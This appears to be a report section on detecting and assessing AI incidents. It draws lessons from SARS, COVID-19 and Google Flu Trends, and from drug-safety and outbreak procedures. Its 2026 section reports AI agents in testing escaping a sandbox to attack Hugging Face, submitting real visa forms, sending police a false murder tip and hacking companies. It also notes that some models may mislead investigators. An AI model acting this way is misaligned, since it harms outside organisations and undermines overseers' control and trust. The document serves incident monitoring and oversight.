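The first known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in Guangdong province, southern China. Eleven days later GPHIN, Canada's news-scanning system, picked up a Chinese-language report of a flu outbreak in mainland China and sent it to WHO. GPHIN could by then collect news in Chinese but could present it only in English or French. Its first English report on the outbreak came on 21 January 2003, 55 days after it picked up the Chinese one. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 and 11 December and learned nothing that pointed to a new disease.

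ProMED, the email service with expert moderators, had its first report on 10 February, when Stephen Cunnion, a retired US Navy doctor, asked whether anyone had heard of an epidemic in Guangzhou. An acquaintance from a teachers' chat room had described closed hospitals and deaths there. The next day, China told WHO of 305 cases and five deaths. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. By then, guests at a Hong Kong hotel had caught the virus from a Guangdong doctor and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. More than 8,000 people eventually fell ill and 774 died.

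It is doubtful that GPHIN detected SARS in November, although many accounts credit it with doing so. Chinese epidemiologists later traced only one small cluster, in Foshan, to that month, and the next known patients fell ill in December. An outbreak large enough to make the news by 27 November may well have been ordinary winter flu, in which case faster translation would not have given earlier warning of SARS.

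Better clues, also in Chinese, came later. Hospital staff in Heyuan, a city in Guangdong, had caught pneumonia from a patient, and on 3 January a local newspaper printed an official denial of an epidemic. A filter might discard such an article because it reports that nothing is happening, but an official denial usually means that a rumour is already circulating. According to the local phone company, people in Guangdong sent a text message about a "fatal flu" in Guangzhou 40 million times on 8 February.

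An analyst who read Chinese and took the denial seriously could have been five weeks ahead of ProMED. Whether the world would have acted five weeks sooner is much less clear, because Chinese rules at the time made information about an infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry released it, and WHO had no other way to confirm a rumour.

### COVID-19 and the silence of GPHIN

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and within hours copies were circulating online. HealthMap's software sent a one-line alert at 11:12 that night, Boston time, and rated its urgency 3 out of 5. Marjorie Pollack, an editor at ProMED, had already heard from a contact in Taiwan about the discussion on Chinese social media. She published a more detailed post less than an hour after HealthMap's alert. BlueDot, a Canadian company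 that sells outbreak warnings, notified its clients on 31 December. The same day, WHO's office in China found a statement on the Wuhan commission's website, and the EIOS system picked up ProMED's post.

| Milestone | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known illness | 16 November 2002 | About 8 December 2019 (disputed) |
| First open-source alert that clearly concerned the disease | 10 February (day 86) | 30 December (day 22) |
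| First official information | 11 February (day 87) | 31 December (day 23) |
| WHO's global alert or emergency declaration | 12 March (day 116) | 30 January (day 53) |

HealthMap came first by less than an hour, and some journalists credited AI with sounding the first alarm, but all these systems were reacting to the same leak. None of them could have found the outbreak much earlier, because almost nothing about it was public. A Wuhan doctor, Zhang Jixian, had reported a suspicious cluster to local officials by 27 December. After SARS, China had built an electronic system for hospitals to report such cases directly to Beijing, but *The New York Times* found in March 2020 that Wuhan's hospitals had deferred to local officials, who withheld the information.

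GPHIN, meanwhile, had stopped sending alerts, its short messages to subscribers in Canada and abroad about events that needed immediate attention. These were separate from its daily report for Canadian officials. *The Globe and Mail* revealed in July 2020 that the last alert had gone out on 24 May 2019, after managers began to require senior approval for each one. The alerts resumed in August 2020.

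The Canadian government appointed an independent panel, chaired by the former senior civil servant Margaret Bloodworth. The panel found in its 2021 final report that GPHIN's analysts had spotted the early reports from Wuhan and promptly told senior management on New Year's Eve. The interruption therefore deprived outside subscribers of a warning, but not the Canadian government. It is hard to say how much those subscribers lost, since anyone could read ProMED's post that night. Canada's auditor general found a more serious failure later in the response, when the public health agency kept rating the risk to Canada as low until mid-March.

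AI incident monitors could easily show subscribers that the channel is still open by sending a message at fixed intervals, even when there is nothing to report, and by publishing the number of alerts that managers held back.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu activity from searches. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method the next year in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common American search queries and tested each one separately against official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the share of doctor visits that involved flu-like illness. The model was:

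logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + error

P is the share of visits, Q is the share of searches that use the query, and logit(x) is ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]. Software ranked the queries by how well they fitted the CDC figures in nine regions, then added them together one by one from the top. The fit was best with 45 queries. On data the researchers had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures and were available one to two weeks sooner.

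With so many candidate queries, some will match by accident. If one irrelevant query in a million happened to follow the flu season, the pool would contain 50 of them, more than the model used. The developers found such queries, including some about high school basketball, and removed them by hand. But they had no similar way to spot a query that was partly about flu and partly about winter.

The weakness became apparent in spring 2009, when a new H1N1 flu virus spread out of season and the model badly underestimated the first wave. Cook, Conrad and colleagues assessed the failure for Google in 2011 and found that people had changed what they searched for, particularly in queries about flu complications. By then Google had introduced a revised model. In the winter of 2012–13 that model overestimated flu, with a peak estimate almost double the CDC's.

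Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from CDC figures that were already weeks old had an average error 36% lower than Google's. They attributed the errors to "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge quantity of data can replace careful measurement, and to changes in the search engine. Google had begun suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably produced more flu searches without more flu. This second explanation is plausible but unproven, because Google never published the 45 queries it used and outsiders couldn't check.

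Google's engineers attributed the overestimates to heavy news coverage, which they said had prompted healthy people to search for flu. Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze replied to Lazer and colleagues in *Science* that this problem was solvable. Their software separated tweets by people who had flu from tweets by people who were worried about it, and it had tracked the 2012–13 season well. Google adjusted its model for news coverage, but Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates for the next season were still too high. Google added CDC data to the model in 2014 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

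Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's estimates with the old CDC figures still gave an average error 25% lower than using the CDC figures alone. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) built on this idea with ARGO, a model that estimates the current week's figure from the previous 52 weeks of official figures and the current volume of about 100 searches. Every week it recalculates all the weights from the latest two years of data and drops queries that no longer help. If Google changes its search page, the model is wrong for a while and then adapts.

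ARGO can adapt only because the CDC keeps publishing the figures it predicts. Google's model went wrong for two years even though anyone could compare it with a weekly official count. AI incident monitors mostly have no such count, so a similar drift could go unnoticed indefinitely. This history is less informative about single reports, because estimating the level of a familiar disease is a different task from noticing the first case of a new harm.

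### The AI laboratory incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's real website. The dates in the table come from news reports, company statements and court papers.

| Step | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the visa forms |
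|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | First half of July, for about two and a half days | One form in May, 19 in August |
| Detection by the developer | Irregular activity noticed in May, but the attack only after Hugging Face reported it | Late September |
| Detection by the affected organisation | By 16 July | None known |
| Official notice | OpenAI told authorities, on dates it has not published | State Department told on 8 October |
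| Publication | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 9 October |

OpenAI's own staff were in the best position to raise the alarm about the first incident. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents were misusing other organisations' resources. No court has ruled on this allegation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. Outside investigators can't settle the matter, because they agreed to examine only 26 June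 to 13 July and not to assess how well OpenAI had responded.

Hugging Face was the next possible source. Its staff detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face then published an account that attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but did not name a developer.

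A program scanning the news could have found that account on 16 July. This was too late to help Hugging Face, but other companies could have had a warning five days before OpenAI's announcement. The program might then have counted the attack twice, because the two announcements named different companies as their source and came five days apart, outside the OECD monitor's four-day window.

California's reporting law didn't produce an earlier warning, because state officials found that the breach fell below its threshold. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

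News scanning could not have detected the visa forms before October. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report that the department processed none of the applications and that its systems were never compromised. No outsider therefore had a reason to complain or call a journalist. The evidence was in Anthropic's records of what its model had done, and presumably among the forms the department received. The first form went undiscovered for at least four months. After finding the problem, Anthropic took one to two weeks to tell the department and one more day to publish.

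Sometimes the affected organisation has the evidence and doesn't recognise it. On 18 July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which landed in a spam folder (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). By then the police had had the message for 81 days. An officer who opened it might have dismissed it as a crank message, because nothing suggests it would have looked like the work of an AI system.

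Late disclosure also distorts the apparent timing of a trend. Most of the dates below come from Ortutay (2026), *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, and the first row comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*.

| Incident | Happened | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model enters an outside organisation's system | January | 9 September |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies in a test | May | 18 September |
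| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| Anthropic model sends the false murder tip | 18 July | 9 October |

A count by publication date would show four incidents between 9 September and 9 October, and none in the months when they happened. Google disclosed its incident only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, so journalists sped up at least one disclosure. Reuters also linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. This is the only case here that a multilingual monitor might have detected early, if the site's owner or users complained in German at the time, but there is no public evidence that they did.

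The publicity in July prompted people to look for similar incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that other developers quickly found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. By 30 July, Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. It had missed the one from January, so even a company searching its own records for a known problem found at most three quarters of the cases. The publicity also did not prevent the 19 visa forms in August. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these later findings as much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal effect on the outside world.

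That document omits the names of the affected organisations, partly at their own request. Officials named the State Department and the Philadelphia police identified themselves, so software had to match an anonymous account with two named ones. Hoefer reports that federal guidance now recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. Those records would at least give investigators the dates.

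Public cases may be a small part of the total. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), California alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control during testing. Many of these may have harmed nobody and would then count as hazards at most.

Access to company records matters far more than better news scanning for incidents inside laboratories, but not for all AI harm. The patient in Porto would know that he was in hospital, and his daughter could complain before the chatbot's developer noticed anything. Matias and Zhang also point out that developers can't observe incidents when other people run copies of openly released models, so the developer's logs would not help with those systems.

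### A court case with no proven AI

Reports can also reach a database too easily. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public tracker of court cases involving material invented by AI. It includes *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a housing case in the English High Court in which a barrister cited five judgments that did not exist. Invented judgments are a typical sign of AI use, but the barrister denied using AI to draft the document.

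In his 2025 judgment on costs, Mr Justice Ritchie declined to find that she had used AI, because she had not given sworn evidence or been cross-examined. That June, two senior judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and lied about it, but they did not decide which. The tracker accepts cases in which a court only implies AI use, so the entry may fit its rules. Counting it as a confirmed AI incident would be a false positive, although nobody has shown that AI was not involved. A monitor needs a separate label for such cases, and applying it requires someone to read the judgment.

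### Why these histories mislead

Case histories usually cover outbreaks that became pandemics and models that failed in public. They leave out the winter flu articles that GPHIN forwarded in other years and that came to nothing, so they can't show how often a similar warning would have been wrong. WHO's systems scan hundreds of thousands of items a week. If one turns out to have been the first sign of a disaster, it will look obvious afterwards, and the others will be forgotten.

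The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an episode ended think the ending was more predictable than people who don't know do. The Heyuan denial reads like an admission now, but in January 2003 it was one local notice among many. The irregular activity at OpenAI in May could likewise have been an unmistakable warning or one of hundreds of odd log entries that month. Determining which would require the company's records from before the attack.

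Researchers could reduce this bias by pairing each famous warning with a random sample of other items from the same week and source, and asking analysts who don't know the outcome which ones they would investigate. This would be hard with SARS, because too many people know the story. It would be easier with AI incidents that few people have heard of, if monitors keep the items they reject.

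## Expert assessment from signal to decision

After an alert, people have to decide whether the harm is real, whether the product caused it, and what to do while they are still unsure. Drug regulators and WHO have written procedures for these decisions, and several proposals for AI borrow from them.

### How drug regulators assess a signal

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes four steps after a signal is detected:

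1. Validation: staff check whether the reports contain enough evidence of a new causal link, or a new aspect of a known one, to justify more work.
2. Confirmation: one country's regulator, or an assessor from the EU's drug safety committee, decides within 30 days whether the committee should discuss the signal.
3. Prioritisation: the committee decides how urgent the matter is and sets a timetable.
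4. Assessment: experts review all the available evidence, including trials and laboratory studies, and recommend what to do.

A "confirmed" signal deserves discussion, but the drug may not have caused the suspected harm. Assessors call a signal "refuted" when they only lack enough evidence to establish a causal link at the time, so it may still be real. Some details may have changed since 2017, because an update of the guideline was scheduled for the second quarter of 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026).

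During validation, staff count the cases that remain after removing duplicates and look for those in which the harm began after the patient took the drug and nothing else explains it. Evidence from dechallenge (stopping the drug to see whether the patient recovers) and rechallenge (giving it again to see whether the reaction returns) is especially useful. Staff also ask whether higher doses do more harm, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and whether the product information already mentions the reaction.

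Many assessors use six categories from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre to judge a single case. The right-hand column below adapts them to the question of whether a chatbot gave a patient a wrong dose.

| Category | For a drug reaction | For the chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains it, and stopping the drug (and restarting it, if necessary) supports the link | The company's log shows the answer, and the same version repeats the error |
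| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping | A genuine screenshot shows the answer, but nobody can test that version |
| Possible | Timing fits, but an illness or another drug could explain it | The patient remembers the advice but also read about doses elsewhere |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and another cause is plausible | The patient had doubled the dose before opening the chatbot |
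| Conditional | Assessors need more data and expect to get them | The company has promised the log |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it | There is no screenshot, and the log is gone |

### The drug procedure applied to a chatbot

Suppose the invented Porto patient is one of four people in three countries who took double doses of blood thinner on the pharmacy chatbot's advice. All four consulted the chatbot after its 2 March update. On 20 March the company withdraws the updated version but refuses to release the conversation records because they are private.

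This signal would easily pass validation because there are four separate patients, the timing fits, and the update offers a plausible mechanism. A doctor can also judge in the usual way whether the dose caused the bleeding. But assessors must also establish what the chatbot told each patient, and for that they depend on the company. The company could turn a "certain" case into an "unassessable" one by deleting a log. A drug company has much less control over the evidence, because most of it is in the patient's body and hospital notes. Assessors of AI incidents should therefore publish the number of unassessable cases and say who failed to supply the evidence.

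Rechallenge could work better for AI than for drugs. Doctors seldom give a patient a drug again if it may have injured them, but investigators can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times without hurting anyone. They may need that many attempts to reproduce a rare error. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose once in 1,000 answers, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing the error at least once, and it takes about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%.

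None of this is possible unless the company has kept the old version, because testing the current one shows only whether the repair worked. Investigators also need the whole conversation, since an earlier message may have affected the answer.

The categories are least useful for harms with many causes. Assessors will nearly always rate a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot as "possible", and they might not rate even one in a thousand such cases as "probable".

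### The four questions for outbreaks

Outbreak officials often can't wait for a full assessment of causes. The International Health Regulations give a country 24 hours to answer, or at least acknowledge, a request from WHO to verify a rumour. National officials decide whether to notify WHO of an event by answering four questions in Annex 2:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
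3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, require notification after a single case, whatever the answers.

The seriousness of the chatbot's error depends on how many other customers got the same answer, which only the company knows. The event is unexpected if the error began with the update, though a sceptic could reply that chatbots always make mistakes. The question about international spread hardly separates serious events from trivial ones, because an update can reach every country overnight. Asking whether the faulty model is still running in other products would be more useful. Trade restrictions are also possible. Italy's data protection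 authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, but mainly over privacy, so such a restriction is a poor measure of physical danger.

Verification is a bigger problem, since no treaty requires a foreign company to answer Portuguese officials within 24 hours.

Officials disagree even about which outbreaks to report. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked the responsible national offices to apply Annex 2 to ten invented events. Median agreement on the decision was 80% for the six events that most offices would have notified and 55% for the other four.

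### Estimating whether a harm is growing

Assessing individual cases doesn't show whether a harm is becoming more common. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for finding out. It starts with a precise question in four parts, called SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. In their main example, the subjects are American users' conversations with chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

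Analysts then estimate harm and exposure for two periods, and the final result is only as reliable as the weakest of these estimates. For each one, they use the best available of four tiers of evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as compulsory crash reports. Tier 2 is a combination of partial sources, and Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts. If that range spans more than a hundredfold, or the experts can't agree, Tier 4 applies and the analyst gives no estimate.

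The two trends together place the harm in one of four classes, or leave it unclassifiable.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating: respond urgently | Mitigating: keep watching |
| Use falling | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue the current approach |

For the chatbot question, nobody had published a count, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated one, mostly from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to the weekly American users of all chatbots, which they estimated at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Multiplying the 2024 average of about 51 million users by 0.15% and 52 weeks gives 4 million conversations. The same calculation for 2025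 gives 12 million.

To estimate harm, the paper uses OpenAI's ratings of its own models and assumes that 60% of responses were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives estimates of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so harm per conversation fell to 0.56 of its earlier value (1.67 ÷ 3). The paper inverts this division in print, as 3 ÷ 1.7 = 0.55, but its conclusion follows from the correct calculation. "Mitigating" is an awkward name for the result, since the total number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds.

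The apparent improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's ratings of the models it released from August 2025. If those models had been no better than the old ones, the estimate for 2025 would be 7.2 million and harm per conversation would not have changed. If ChatGPT improved but its competitors, with about 40% of use, did not, the estimate would be about 5.3 million and harm per conversation would have fallen only to about 0.73. OpenAI also measured these rates on conversations it described as challenging. The failure rate in ordinary conversations was probably lower, so 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high, even if the direction is right.

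Mengesha and colleagues give "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, which is an adjusted figure rather than an ordinary probability. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, which implies a probability of about 82% that harm per conversation fell and just under 14% that it rose. The method subtracts the second probability from the first, which leaves about 69%, and labels the other 31% unclassifiable. It then divides the 69% between falling and rising in their original proportions, which gives about 59% and 10%.

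This adjustment is deliberately cautious, but neither 82% nor 58.6% accounts for the main doubt, which is whether OpenAI's ratings are right and apply to other companies. The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure, so an error in the number of users would largely cancel out.

The method is more convincing where an official count of harm exists. For self-driving vehicles, American crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because the researchers scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. The rate still falls if only one share is used, to about 4.4 with the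 share of miles or about 7.5 with the share of crash reports.

### Who was asked

Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals between January and April 2026, 31 by video and 11 in writing. Ten were consultants or independent advisers, seven worked in financial services, seven in civil society, six in academia and five in government. The rest came from technical research (3), healthcare (2), the media (1) and technology (1). A later survey drew 44 responses, 29 of them from people already consulted. About 80% of respondents said they would use the method themselves, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the methodology was sound.

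This is good evidence that people who already work on AI risk are interested, but weaker evidence that they would spend the one or two hours each question takes, since saying so does not commit them to it. The listed roles include no practising clinicians, and nobody took part as a victim of AI harm. The paper also reports that respondents found it especially hard to know which harms were increasing, but in the published data 23 of the 44 chose the "easy" side of the printed scale and 13 the "hard" side. The scale may be printed backwards.

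Agreement was also limited among the three or four human raters who judged whether database entries matched a monitoring question. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.56 for self-driving injuries and 0.68 for chatbots, so people can interpret even a precise question differently.

### Six phases and the deepfake series

For the six phases that they applied to self-driving incidents, Abraham and colleagues borrowed from the way health officials classify epidemics.

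| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents stay at a high level relative to use |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls reduce their rate and severity |
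| Rare and mitigated | Controls keep incidents infrequent and minor |

They also applied the scheme to 296 deepfake incidents, with 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025. After adjusting for the popularity of deepfake tools and public attention, the software divided the series into segments and assigned each a phase. The result for the most recent period depends on seemingly minor choices.

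| Version of the analysis | Label for the most recent segment |
|---|---|
| Three segments, simplified phases | Endemic and unmitigated |
| Three segments, all six phases | Endemic and mitigated |
| Five segments, all six phases | Rare and mitigated |

The last label covers February to September 2025, when the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier segment. The software labelled this period "rare" because the tools' popularity had risen even faster. Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic and unmitigated" for their main text because nobody had shown that any outside measure reduced the risk at a structural level. That is a reasonable judgement, but it is the researchers' and not the model's output. They also describe the shift to an endemic state as irreversible, although in the five-segment version the adjusted risk had fallen back below their threshold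 by 2025.

Their forecasts disagree just as much. Three standard methods predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

The researchers also compared risk before and after 22 policies and other measures, and found a statistically significant fall after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020. The database was then recording only about one deepfake incident every three or four months, so comparing the three months before the change with the three months after it involves very few incidents. The result only weakly supports their conclusion that platforms can reduce deepfake harm where international agreements can't.

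### Expert declarations or fixed rules

Abraham and colleagues conclude from such results that a panel of experts should declare the phase, using the models as one source of evidence. Experts can consider facts missing from the counts, such as a company's expansion into new cities or whether anyone has the power to stop the harm. Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but nobody could stop the use of deepfake software that anonymous users had copied thousands of times.

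As a demonstration of expert judgement, the researchers read the database's self-driving reports without using the official collision figures and identified three turning points in California, including Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they had already analysed those figures, and no independent panel took part, so the exercise doesn't test expert judgement.

A fixed scale is the main alternative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 for AI systems that escape human control. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

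Fixed rules are faster than expert assessment because nobody has to convene a meeting. WHO's emergency committee was divided over the new coronavirus when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, so the emergency declaration came a week later. Rules are also more consistent, since a small Portuguese company and a large American one face the same threshold. And they are harder to influence quietly. With an automatic rule, GPHIN's managers could have held back its alerts only by changing the rule, which outsiders could have noticed if the rule was public.

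A written scale still needs interpretation. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, which points to Level 1, but they harmed an outside company, which points to Level 4. Someone also has to decide when incidents are "widespread". Duplicate reports and bursts of publicity can trigger any rule that depends on counts.

A rule that forces experts to decide would probably work better. For example, three verified cases of the same serious harm could require a panel to meet within 48 hours and publish its reasons, including any dissent. If the panel failed to meet, a provisional warning would go out automatically. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations already combines rules and judgement, with automatic notification for a few diseases and expert judgement for everything else.

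### Reporting systems and the power to act

A panel can decide little without evidence from inside companies. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose an American system for reporting adverse events involving AI. They compared 11 existing systems, mostly for medicines, transport and cybersecurity, and recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events while letting users and other companies report anything else voluntarily. They want the list to be short at first because broad duties can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. But early signs of a new harm, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time, would then be reported only if someone volunteered them.

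Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that such reports would still lack exposure figures. A reporting duty should therefore include the number of users or conversations.

Matias and Zhang argue that reports should come from the whole supply chain. In the Porto case, the pharmacy chain would know how many customers used the chatbot, the software company would know what instructions it had given the model, and the model's developer would know which version was running. New York's RAISE Act creates an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law, but covers only the most advanced models and their developers. Matias and Zhang also call for strong conflict-of-interest standards and warn that some models have an incentive to mislead investigators.

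Legal powers to demand logs are incomplete. Under European data protection law, the man in Porto can ask for his own conversation and should normally get it within a month, but he can't ask for other customers'. People who run public incident databases can't compel anyone to release logs. A regulator would need the power to order a company to preserve its logs and the model version as soon as a signal passes validation. Independent reviewers could then read only the answers about blood thinners, with names removed, which would meet most of the privacy objection.

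People and companies also need protection when they report. Gailmard and colleagues suggest anonymous channels and a "safe harbour", which would spare companies from penalties if they reported promptly and openly and had not been wilfully negligent. American pilots can already report mistakes to a system run by NASA, separate from the agency that licenses them, and gain some protection from penalties. For AI, the protection should not cover victims' claims, since the Porto patient should not lose his right to compensation because the company was honest with a regulator. Abraham and colleagues suggest that regional safety centres could train local investigators and take anonymous reports. They propose deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

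Existing agencies may be enough for public warnings in many cases. Gailmard and colleagues note that American regulators for medicines, consumer protection and road safety already have enforcement and recall powers that apply to unsafe AI products. But these regulators often lack information. In Portugal, the medicines regulator could probably warn pharmacies without waiting for a new AI agency. It should do so even though the company has withdrawn the faulty version, because some customers who asked about blood thinners between 2 and 20 March may still be taking the wrong dose.
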